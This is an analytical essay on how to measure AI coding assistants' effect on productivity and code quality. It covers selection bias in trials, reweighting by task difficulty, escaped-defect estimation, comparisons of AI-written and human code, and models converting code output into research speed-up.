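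Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, as METR's study required, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR didn't allow AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

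The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most.

The same preference for using AI on the tasks that suit it makes AI look better in a company's logs. Developers who kept their most AI-friendly tasks out of METR's trial presumably did them with an agent, so an employer's count of AI work would include those sessions but not the tasks they prefer to do by hand.

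METR is considering several ways to address the problem. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone a fixed task to do with or without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

### Holding the task mix fixed

A company that already has its logs can correct for a changing mix by reweighting. It works out the edit rate separately for each level of difficulty, then averages those rates using the same shares every time:

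*adjusted rate = (fixed share of easy tasks × edit rate on easy tasks) + (fixed share of hard tasks × edit rate on hard tasks)*

In the example of the better model, the raw rate rose from 15% to 27.5%. If the company applies the old mix, with 90% easy tasks, to both years, the adjusted rate falls from 15% to 7.5%. If it applies the new mix, with 90% hard tasks, the adjusted rate falls from 55% to 27.5%. The adjusted rate halves with either mix, as the edit rate did on each kind of task.

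The choice of mix matters more when progress is uneven. Suppose the edit rate falls from 10% to 2% on easy tasks but only from 60% to 54% on hard ones. The adjusted rate then falls by about half with the old mix, from 15% to 7.2%, but by only about a tenth with the new mix, from 55% to 48.8%. Both figures are correct, but a company that published only the first would overstate how well its AI handles the work it now does.

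Economists have the same difficulty with price indices, since people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. METR (2026) applies their reasoning to productivity. In its example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of pull requests. The old day's work (four of each) would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work (four documents and eight pull requests) would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the two figures would be 67% and 200%, a range too wide to be much use.

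That result assumes people choose tasks to get the most value from their time, so it doesn't guarantee that the true improvement in corrections lies between the two adjusted rates. Publishing both would still show how much the estimate depends on the mix of tasks.

Anthropic already makes this kind of adjustment elsewhere. To find out whether expert users succeed more often than novices, it compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. The March 2026 staff poll on productivity with Mythos Preview asked only about projects people would have been working on regardless.

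### When the difficulty labels move

Reweighting only works if "hard" means the same thing each time. METR makes this criticism of an earlier estimate of Claude's effect on productivity, which grouped requests under standard job tasks. Claude may translate one paragraph five times as fast as a person without making all of a translator's work five times faster. If people move towards the tasks within each group that suit AI best, the measured speed-up can be huge even when there is almost no gain in value. Similarly, a team's "hard" tasks can get easier while their share of the total stays constant.

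The boundary between labels can also move. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, people correct 5% of the 40 simple ones, 30% of the 20 middling ones and 70% of the 40 difficult ones. The judge first labels the middling tasks "easy" and a year later labels them "hard".

| | "Easy" tasks corrected | "Hard" tasks corrected | All tasks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling tasks labelled easy | 8 of 60 (13%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 36 of 100 |
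| Middling tasks labelled hard | 2 of 40 (5%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 36 of 100 |

The correction rate has fallen at both levels, although only the labels have changed. Reweighting to an even split between the two levels makes the measure worse, because the adjusted rate falls from 42% to 31% while the raw rate correctly stays at 36%.

This is hard to rule out when an AI assigns the labels. In Anthropic's study of agents' autonomy, Claude assigned the difficulty levels and also judged success. A judge that reads the whole transcript may rate a task as hard because the agent struggled with it. As models improve, the same tasks will go smoothly, and the judge may start to rate them as routine. The top difficulty level would then contain only the tasks that still cause trouble, and progress at that level would look slower than it is. Switching to a newer judge could also shift the boundaries between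 levels in either direction.

Labels based on human effort have problems too. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Two jobs that pay a person the same can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for an AI, so comparing tasks of equal price may not hold difficulty fixed.

### How much of Anthropic's fall selection could explain

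A changing mix of tasks could explain much of the fall in interventions per session, from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, because that figure averages over all of the staff's sessions. If easy sessions needed 2 interventions and hard ones 8, a drop in hard sessions from 57% to 22% of the total would produce the whole fall. That would be a drastic change in four months, and it would reverse the earlier trend towards harder work, but a smaller shift could have caused part of the fall.

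The success chart is harder to attribute to a change in which tasks are given to AI, because it shows each of the four difficulty levels separately. Anthropic warns in the caption that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations, but a lasting change in workload would cause a lasting shift. The essay doesn't give the number of sessions at each level, which would help show whether the boundaries between levels had moved.

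Simple selection effects can't explain all of this. Giving Claude more easy tasks would lower the overall correction rate without changing the rate at each difficulty level. Moving the boundaries between levels would change only the rates at each level. Anthropic reports improvement both overall and at each level, so for selection to explain the results, tasks must also have become easier within levels. This could happen if people learned which open-ended problems Claude can solve and kept the rest for themselves. But earlier figures, which don't depend on anyone's rating of difficulty, show the same staff giving Claude more feature and design work.

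Success on open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months, and the mix of tasks would have to change a lot to produce that rise alone. Suppose open-ended tasks had always been of two kinds, one where Claude succeeds 90% of the time and one where it succeeds 10% of the time. Without a better model, the share of the first kind would have to grow from 20% to more than 82%, while the judge still classed them all as open-ended. A more plausible shift, from 20% to 40%, would raise the success rate by 16 points.

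Data from outside customers suggest that the real differences between tasks are less extreme than that. According to The Decoder, when customers used Claude through their own software, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. At those rates, replacing every long task with a short one would raise the success rate by only about 15 points. This comparison probably understates the effect of difficulty, since customers may attempt only the long tasks they expect to work, and length is a crude measure of difficulty.

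Task selection may even have lowered the newest models' success rates in the chart that compares models. Anthropic (2026) found that outside users choose Opus, its most intelligent class of model, more often for the kinds of work that pay higher wages. If staff likewise save their most difficult problems for the newest model, its success rate will be lower than it would be on the older models' tasks.

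Task selection could plausibly explain some of the 50 points, but probably not most of them. Anthropic's speed-optimisation test supports this, because every model gets the same task and the gains are still large. But the test covers one narrow kind of work, so it can't show how much of the improvement on open-ended tasks came from better models and how much from people learning what to ask for.

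## Counting the defects that get past review

Counting escaped defects, the flaws still in the code when it is merged, helps show whether human edits are falling because the code is better or because review is weaker. A company that knew how many flaws its reviewers had found and how many had escaped could work out how many the code had before review and what share the reviewers caught. But the company can't count the escaped defects directly, because some may still be undiscovered.

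The company also has to choose between counting escaped defects per line and counting the total. If a team merges eight times as much code and each line is half as likely to contain an escaped defect, the code has improved, but users face four times as many defects. Only defects per line can show whether the AI writes better code.

### Why recent code looks too good

Testers measure how much a check catches with the defect detection percentage:

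*defect detection percentage = defects found by review ÷ (defects found by review + defects found later) × 100*

ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines defect detection percentage as the number of defects found in a stage of testing, divided by the sum of that number and the number found afterwards by any means.

Say reviewers find 40 flaws in 100 changes. A month after the merge, users and other engineers have found another 5, so the reviewers caught 40 of the 45 known flaws, or 89%. After a year, users and other engineers have found 20 in total, and the reviewers' share has dropped to 40 of 60, or 67%. The reviewers' work is the same in both calculations. Grove Consultants (2004) made this point in training slides, with a region marked "Not found - yet" in a diagram of a project's defects.

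This bias is larger when a company's output is growing quickly. If output doubles every quarter, about half of all the code the company has ever merged is less than three months old, and few of the defects in that half have had time to surface. Comparing changes at the same age is fairer, for example by counting only defects found within 90 days of the merge. Even then, the comparison assumes that people search merged code as thoroughly as they used to. If they have stopped reading it, fewer defects will surface in 90 days. If they have started scanning it with AI, more will surface, and new code will look worse than old code that nobody scanned at that age.

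Some defects are never found. If the example contains another 20 of these, the reviewers' true detection rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and waiting longer won't reveal that rate.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers adopted the method in 1992. Two people review the same code separately, and the overlap between their lists takes the place of the marked fish:

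*N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that each reviewer found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose Ana finds 30 flaws and Ben finds 20, with 12 on both lists. Ben has found 12 of Ana's 30, or 40%. If he is equally good at finding the flaws that Ana missed, then his 20 flaws are 40% of the total, which is 50. Together they have found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain unfound. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 65 because of chance alone.

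The formula usually gives too low a total because it assumes that Ben does as well on the flaws Ana missed as on the ones she found. A flaw that is hard for one person tends to be hard for the other, so he usually does worse on the ones she missed. For example, a piece of code might have 100 flaws, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding any subtle one. Each will find about 45, with 32 or 33 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 62. Together they will have found 57 or 58, so they will conclude that about 5 are left when there are more than 40.

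Studies of real inspections found the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that with fewer than four reviewers, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and improved the results with a correction factor based on experience. But a factor learned from human reviewers may not suit AI reviewers, and companies replace their models so often that they have little time to learn a new factor.

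Using similar models as reviewers is likely to make the bias worse. If two copies of a model both believe that a library function sorts its output when it doesn't, neither will flag code that relies on the sorting. Neither list can include such flaws, so the estimate leaves them out completely. If the same model also wrote the code, these flaws will be overrepresented, because the model had a chance to avoid the mistakes it can recognise. So when two Claude reviewers agree closely about Claude's code, the formula gives a low number of remaining flaws whether they found nearly everything or missed the same flaws.

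AI-only review is already common. Duma and colleagues found that in open-source projects where both agents and people contribute, agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review. The reviewing agents weren't necessarily the same model that wrote the code, and a different model should give a better estimate. The formula can also give far too high an estimate of the number of flaws if one reviewer looks only for security holes and another only for slow code, because their lists will barely overlap.

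### Planting faults

A company can also plant flaws in the code and count how many the reviewers catch. ISTQB calls this fault seeding and lists estimating how many defects remain as one of its purposes. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 40%. If they also find 24 real flaws in the same code, it probably contained about 60, so about 36 escaped.

This works only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. People who invent bugs tend to choose recognisable ones, such as a flipped comparison or a missing check, while a real bug may come from misunderstanding what the customer wanted. If the planted flaws are easier to find, the measured detection rate will be too high, so the estimate of how many real flaws escaped will be too low. Twenty planted flaws is also a small sample. A measured detection rate of 40% could reflect a true rate of about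 20% to 60%, which would put the total number of real flaws between 40 and 120.

Mutation testing plants defects automatically, but it evaluates the tests instead of the reviewers. A tool makes a small change to working code, for example turning "more than zero rows" into "zero or more rows" in the export function, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests can detect that kind of mistake. If they all pass, the altered version has survived, and the tests may have a gap. Google runs mutation testing on the changed lines during code review and shows engineers some of the surviving versions so that they can add a test.

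The share of altered versions that the tests catch is useful when AI writes the tests, because a model can produce hundreds of tests that pass without checking much. The main nuisance is that some alterations don't change what the program does, so no test could catch them. A more serious limitation is that mutation testing treats the current behaviour as correct. If Claude misunderstood which rows the export should contain and wrote tests for the wrong rows, those tests could catch every alteration and still pass when the file is wrong.

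### Tracing failures back to their cause

Other measures start from problems that somebody has noticed. The best known method for tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is SZZ, named for its three inventors' initials. It takes a bug fix, identifies the lines the fix altered, and uses the version-control history to find the previous change to those lines. If an engineer repairs line 40 of the export code in March and the history shows that Claude wrote that line in January, SZZ traces the bug to the January change. A company could run this on all its fixes and compare how often they trace back to AI-written and human-written changes.

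Tracing a bug through the history often leads to the wrong change. If somebody re-indented line 40 in February, simple versions of SZZ identify the re-indenting as the source of the bug. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes this problem and some attempts to correct it. If the bug is a missing line, the fix only adds code, so there is no old line to trace. Finding the fixes is also error-prone, because researchers often search for words like "fix" in the message that accompanies a change. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a check of one well-known study, where 36% of the changes labelled as bug fixes by keyword were something else.

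Companies more often track the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure serious enough to need a rollback or an urgent repair. It is easy to collect and measures something users care about, but it also depends on how the team divides its work into releases. If AI lets a team ship eight times as many releases, each smaller than before, and users experience three times as many failures, the rate still falls by more than 60%. It also leaves out every flaw that people tolerate or fix without urgency.

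### Bugs and security flaws in AI-written code

Most public data come from open-source projects and compare AI-written code with human-written code from the same period. These comparisons show whether AI-written code that people have accepted contains unusually many defects. They are only indirect evidence about the argument from falling corrections, which concerns a trend within one company.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic code scanner on 19,816 files written with AI help and 36,467 human-written files from the same projects, matched for language and, where possible, size. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared how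 often projects revert commits by different agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose 30-day count of verified fixes was described earlier, also include a human comparison.

| Measure | AI | Human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
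| Commits reverted, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Commits reverted, OpenHands | 1.4% | 1.0% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Scanner errors per 1,000 lines | 0.84 | 0.85 | Mao and colleagues |
| High-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 | Mao and colleagues |

The two studies that look for bug fixes both find more of them in AI-written code. Within the same projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimate that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller put the rate of bug fixes at 1.51 times the human rate (1.06 to 2.16). Both intervals come close to 1, so the true difference could be small, and the absolute gap is only about 13 extra fixes per thousand pull requests.

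Differences in the kind of work could explain some of this gap. Khosravani and Mockus report that 43% of agents' pull requests in a large public dataset added features, compared with 29% of people's, and new features plausibly need more repairs than documentation does. But the commits they could attribute to Claude Code were bug fixes more often than human commits in the same projects. That might partly explain why projects reverted Claude Code's commits less often, since people have little reason to undo a fix that works.

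Attempts to trace bugs to their origin suggest that AI is less likely than people to introduce them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a change that later caused a bug. Khosravani and Mockus looked at which commit had last touched a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But their method counts only fixes by humans, and in Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines, so it probably misses many of the bugs that AI introduces.

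The evidence on security is more consistent. Mao and colleagues found twice as many high-severity security alerts in the AI files, though slightly fewer critical ones. Xia and Miller, using a different scanner, found that agents' commits introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity findings per changed line as human commits. Scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws that don't match a known pattern, so alerts aren't the same as escaped defects. The difference also depends on the language. In Mao and colleagues' files, AI-written JavaScript had 4.02 high-severity alerts per thousand lines, compared with 1.14 for human-written JavaScript. But in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, the AI code had far fewer than the human code.

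Mao and colleagues also report that people changed 2.0% of the AI files within 90 days and 0.3% of the human ones. That comparison is unreliable because the commits containing the human files touched an average of 345 files each, against 93 for the AI ones, so many of those commits may have been bulk uploads of code that nobody was working on. The AI files also came from projects where somebody had left a comment naming the tool, usually ChatGPT, and may not resemble what an agent produces today.

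So the AI-written code that open-source projects accepted in 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more bug fixes than human code and had more security weaknesses, but these studies don't suggest that it was several times worse. Much of it came from models that companies have since replaced, and none of the studies measures whether the number of defects per change that get past review has fallen from one model to the next.

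### Whether corrections before the merge predict defects after it

One result from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggests that corrections carry some information about the quality of merged code. Among agents' pull requests in the same project that changed about the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix later. Changes that needed a lot of rework before the merge evidently tended to have more bugs left afterwards.

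But this compares changes reviewed in the same project within the same few months. It doesn't follow that a project whose corrections fall over several years has fewer escaped defects, because the way people review may have changed over that time. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues pooled all the projects, pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments, as we would expect if some comments were missing because nobody noticed the bugs.

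Xia and Miller examined the role of review more directly by comparing projects. When the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, people and agents changed a project's AI-written lines about 6% more often relative to its human-written lines. The result is barely statistically significant, and it covers all changes, not only bug fixes. Together, the six project characteristics they tested, including this one, explained only 6% of the differences between projects.

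### Whether code that lasts is good code

Some researchers measure how long AI-written lines survive before anyone changes or deletes them. Survival is easier to measure than defects, because nobody has to decide what counts as a bug. GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, reported that developers were rewriting more and more code within two weeks as AI assistants spread, which raised the worry that AI code was disposable.

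*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 648,959 lines of code from 215 projects and found no sign that AI-written code was disposable. When each pull request counted equally, AI-written lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be changed at any given time, a difference that came mainly from Copilot and Codex. When each line counted equally, so that a few huge pull requests dominated the result, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

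A line of code can survive for reasons unrelated to its quality. It may belong to a feature that nobody uses, or the team may be afraid to touch code that nobody understands. Lewis's blog post *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, which also promotes automated review, describes an earlier version of the survival study that seemed to support neglect as an explanation. In that version, bug fixes made up 26.3% of changes to AI code and 23% of changes to human code. The researchers suggested that developers may avoid changing code they didn't write, so AI code lasts longer and keeps its bugs longer.

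That evidence has since weakened. In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the changes, checked the results against 618 changes they had labelled by hand, and corrected for the models' errors. Bug fixes then made up about 24% of the changes to code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, and about the same share for the other agents and for humans. Neglect could still partly explain why AI-written code lasts, but the types of change are no longer evidence for it.

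The same paper shows how easily a survival figure can mislead. Rahman and colleagues analysed their data in 88 defensible ways. One pull request contained 42% of all of Devin's lines, and later changes touched fewer than 5% of those lines. Comparing across projects, Devin's code was about 10% less likely to be changed than human code if every line counted equally, but 19% more likely if every pull request counted equally. Neither difference was reliable once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

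They also reran other teams' methods on their own data. With Xia and Miller's method, AI-written code received 32% fewer bug-fixing changes than human code when they used keywords for most of the labels, and 37% more when they used language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results don't refute Xia and Miller, who studied other projects and whose classifier agreed with a human much better than these keyword rules did. But they mean that a company could publish an honest figure for how well its AI-written code lasts and get the opposite answer with a different counting method.

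Survival figures also don't show who makes the changes. People made 88% of the commits that changed AI-written code in Rahman and colleagues' data, and Sawada and colleagues found a similar share in theirs.

### Anthropic's review of its past incidents

The closest thing to escaped-defect data from inside an AI company is Anthropic's estimate, mentioned earlier, that its Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The sample contains only bugs that people missed, so it can't show what share of all bugs people catch. Engineers may have caught hundreds of others.

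The estimate does show that good engineers let through serious bugs that a machine could have found by reading the same code. That is a strong argument for adding AI review and a reason not to treat human approval as proof that a change is sound.

This figure would be easier to interpret alongside its reverse, the share of human-caught bugs that Claude would also have caught. If Claude also caught a third of those, its mistakes would be roughly independent of people's, and the two-reviewer formula would work fairly well. If it caught 80% of them, Claude and the engineers would mostly find and miss the same bugs, and a simple estimate of the bugs that both miss would be much too low.

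Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or of false alarms. A reviewer that flags every tenth line will catch many bugs, but engineers will soon ignore it. Anthropic's engineers reject very few of the reviewer's current findings, so false alarms probably aren't a big problem. A retrospective test also has to keep the later fix and any discussion of the incident away from the model, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it did this.

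Most importantly, the result is evidence of how well Claude reviews code and provides almost no evidence of how well it writes code. Anthropic credits the code to engineers who are "among the best in the world", which suggests that people wrote most of it. It does not report what share of the incidents came from lines Claude wrote, or how the number of incidents per thousand code changes has varied over time. Either figure would be much better evidence about AI-written code than the falling correction rate. Anthropic could probably produce both, since it already attributes merged lines to Claude.

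The missing rate is important because output has grown so much. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code, and each line is as likely as before to cause an incident, there will be more than five times as many incidents even if a reviewer stops a third of the bugs. To keep incidents at their previous level, the remaining bugs per line would have to fall by another 81%. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a lot of the extra code is probably tests and internal tools that can't take the website down, but a company can still have more incidents even when its code and review have both improved.

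### Errors in research code

Most of these measures depend on somebody noticing the defect. On a website, somebody usually will, because users complain if the export button fails. Some failures in research code are also hard to miss, such as when an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. But a flaw in research code can go unnoticed if it produces a wrong number that looks like a finding.

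Consider a script that scores a model on 100 test questions. The model answers 70 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and runs out of time on the other 10. If the script drops the unanswered questions instead of counting them as wrong, it reports a score of 70 out of 90, or 78%, when the score should be 70%. Suppose a new training method then makes the model slower, and it answers 66 correctly and 14 incorrectly, and runs out of time on 20. The script reports 66 out of 80, or 82.5%. The researchers conclude that the method helped, although the model now answers fewer questions correctly. The script never crashes and may pass all its tests, so nobody has a reason to revert it.

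Such a flaw is also unlikely to surface later. Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints or surprises them, so errors that make a new idea look good are more likely to go unnoticed. Other people may build on the result, and if their experiments don't work, they may blame the idea, their own code or bad luck. A team could have a defect detection percentage close to 100% and hardly any reverts because almost nobody discovers its errors.

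People have to check results as well as code to find these errors. Running the scoring script on a test set with a known correct score and some unanswered questions would have exposed this bug in seconds. People can also have someone write a separate version of the analysis and compare the results. But if the same model writes both versions, it may drop the unanswered questions both times, and the matching numbers will make a wrong result look confirmed.

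## From writing code to doing AI research

Even if the first three premises hold and Claude writes much better code than it did a year ago, it isn't clear how much more AI research gets done as a result. Better code first raises coding speed, meaning how fast a person finishes a given piece of code with AI's help. Coding speed affects researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher produces in a given time, including plans and analyses as well as code. Researcher uplift contributes to the R&D speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. That pace also depends on computing power. The gain usually shrinks from each of these measures to the next.

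Suppose a piece of code takes an engineer ten hours to write by hand. With an AI agent it takes two hours, one to give instructions and check the result and one to correct it. If a better model cuts correction time by three quarters, the job takes an hour and a quarter. The table uses two formulas, explained below, to estimate the effect on research, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

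| | Hours for the job | Coding speed | Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 5× | 2.24× | 1.56× |
| Corrections down by 75% | 1.25 | 8× | 2.83× | 1.77× |
| No corrections at all | 1 | 10× | 3.16× | 1.88× |

A 75% fall in corrections therefore makes research about 14% faster, and eliminating the rest adds only another 6%. If corrections had taken 1.8 of the two hours, the same 75% fall would have made research about 36% faster. The number of corrections doesn't measure how long they took, so nobody can tell from it which case applies.

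### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In July, Kwa worked out how much researcher uplift the increase would imply if the new lines were as good as the old ones.

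Kwa uses a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a job to what comes out. The simplest common one, Cobb-Douglas, gives:

*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code raises research output by about 41%.

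The uplift depends heavily on β. It is 2 if coding was a third of the job and 4.3 if coding was 70%. Kwa reports substantial uncertainty about β and kept it fixed for simplicity.

One might expect the answer to depend just as much on whether code can replace other kinds of work. Kwa compares the extremes to shoes and spreads. If code and other work go together like left and right shoes, extra code is almost worthless without extra ideas to test. If they are more like butter and margarine, a researcher can make up for a lack of ideas by writing more code, perhaps by trying everything. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for the shoes and high for the spreads. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ is 1. For other values, Kwa uses a more general formula, in which g is the coding speed:

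*researcher uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))*

Anthropic hasn't published g. But if researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, an eightfold rise in code determines g for each value of σ.

| σ | Coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
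| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. For code output to rise eightfold, AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast, which frees enough time for other work that the uplift is still 2.75. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed produces the same rise in code output. The uplift is therefore almost the same in both cases.

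They cancel this closely partly by luck. To a first approximation, σ makes no difference when code output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If output per person keeps growing, say to twenty times the old level, the estimate will depend much more on σ.

The model also assumes that people write code only when nothing else would help research more. If other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers who used to code half the time would never produce more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as evidence that there is no such bottleneck. A sceptic could instead conclude from the same reasoning that much of the new code doesn't help research. Kwa concedes that people may write some of it for fun, for convenience or because of company policy.

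### Wordier code and less useful code

AI may also need more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and Kwa estimates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true figure is the central one of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", eight times as many lines do only 4.4 times the work. The simple model then gives an uplift of 2.1 instead of 2.83.

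Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI wrote most of the code even at the start of that period, so the later increases can't come mainly from AI replacing humans who wrote more concise code. But Kwa also notes that code could become bloated because researchers no longer have time to read it, which is plausible at a company that describes human review as a bottleneck.

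AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, too. Kwa models this by assuming that when AI makes low-stakes code eight times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code only twice as fast. The uplift is then between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time used to go to low-stakes work. Allowing for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush says that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. The eightfold figure is an average,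 so a few people who run agents all day could account for much of it.

Kwa's central estimate after these allowances is about 2.5, counting only coding agents. That could be too low. If AI also made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would become 3.22.

Extra work that takes little effort can also lower the edit rate. A large amount of barely useful code would therefore make the two figures seem to support each other, although neither would reflect much extra research.

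### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

A researcher who works 2.83 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need computing power. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

*R&D speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45*

Kwa holds computing power constant to isolate AI's contribution. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an R&D speed-up of 1.77, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa doesn't find the smaller number reassuring, because computing power is tripling every year by Kwa's estimate, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually.

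Cotra gives another reason the gain shrinks. AI models improve through better methods and larger training runs, and faster researchers directly improve only the methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming training runs keep growing at the old rate. If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

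Kwa treats the 1.77 as an overall speed-up. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies Greenblatt's formula only to software progress, meaning better methods. On that reading, an eightfold rise in code would raise the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.4 or 1.5, even if every line were as good as before.

### Choosing the next step

These calculations assume that AI helps only with code. Anthropic tested Claude on another part of research, deciding what to try next. At 129 moments in research work, it compared the step Claude proposed with the one a person had taken. Claude's step was better 51% of the time with an earlier model and 64% with a later one. Where the person's step was strong, however, Claude's was better only about 20% of the time.

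With 129 moments, each overall percentage could be off by eight or nine points by chance. The percentages also depend on which moments Anthropic chose. If a third of the moments involved a strong human move and the later model scored 20% on those, it must have beaten the person about 86% of the time on the rest. A sample with more strong human moves would have given the model a lower overall score.

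Claude therefore seems most useful for research judgement as a second opinion that catches poor decisions, which could prevent many wasted experiments. But it doesn't replace a good researcher's best decisions, and those may matter disproportionately if a few ideas account for much of the progress.

The correction rate may not reflect this difference. If a researcher accepts a mediocre suggestion from Claude instead of thinking of a better one, nothing in the log shows that anything went wrong.

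### What staff say about their own speed

The staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people. Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers an effect of that size very unlikely.

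The poll also fits poorly with Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, published a month later. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold researcher uplift speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.1. But according to Kwa, Anthropic reported an acceleration "well short of" a doubling, concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. The staff may have been thinking mainly of the kinds of work that AI does well.

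METR's criticisms of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report apply to some extent here. Besides the problems already described, METR found the questions too coarse and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It recommended a larger sample, more answer options and other evidence that might give earlier warning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report.

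Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. That result is weak evidence about the effect of today's models, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. But the trial shows that a sincere estimate can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down.

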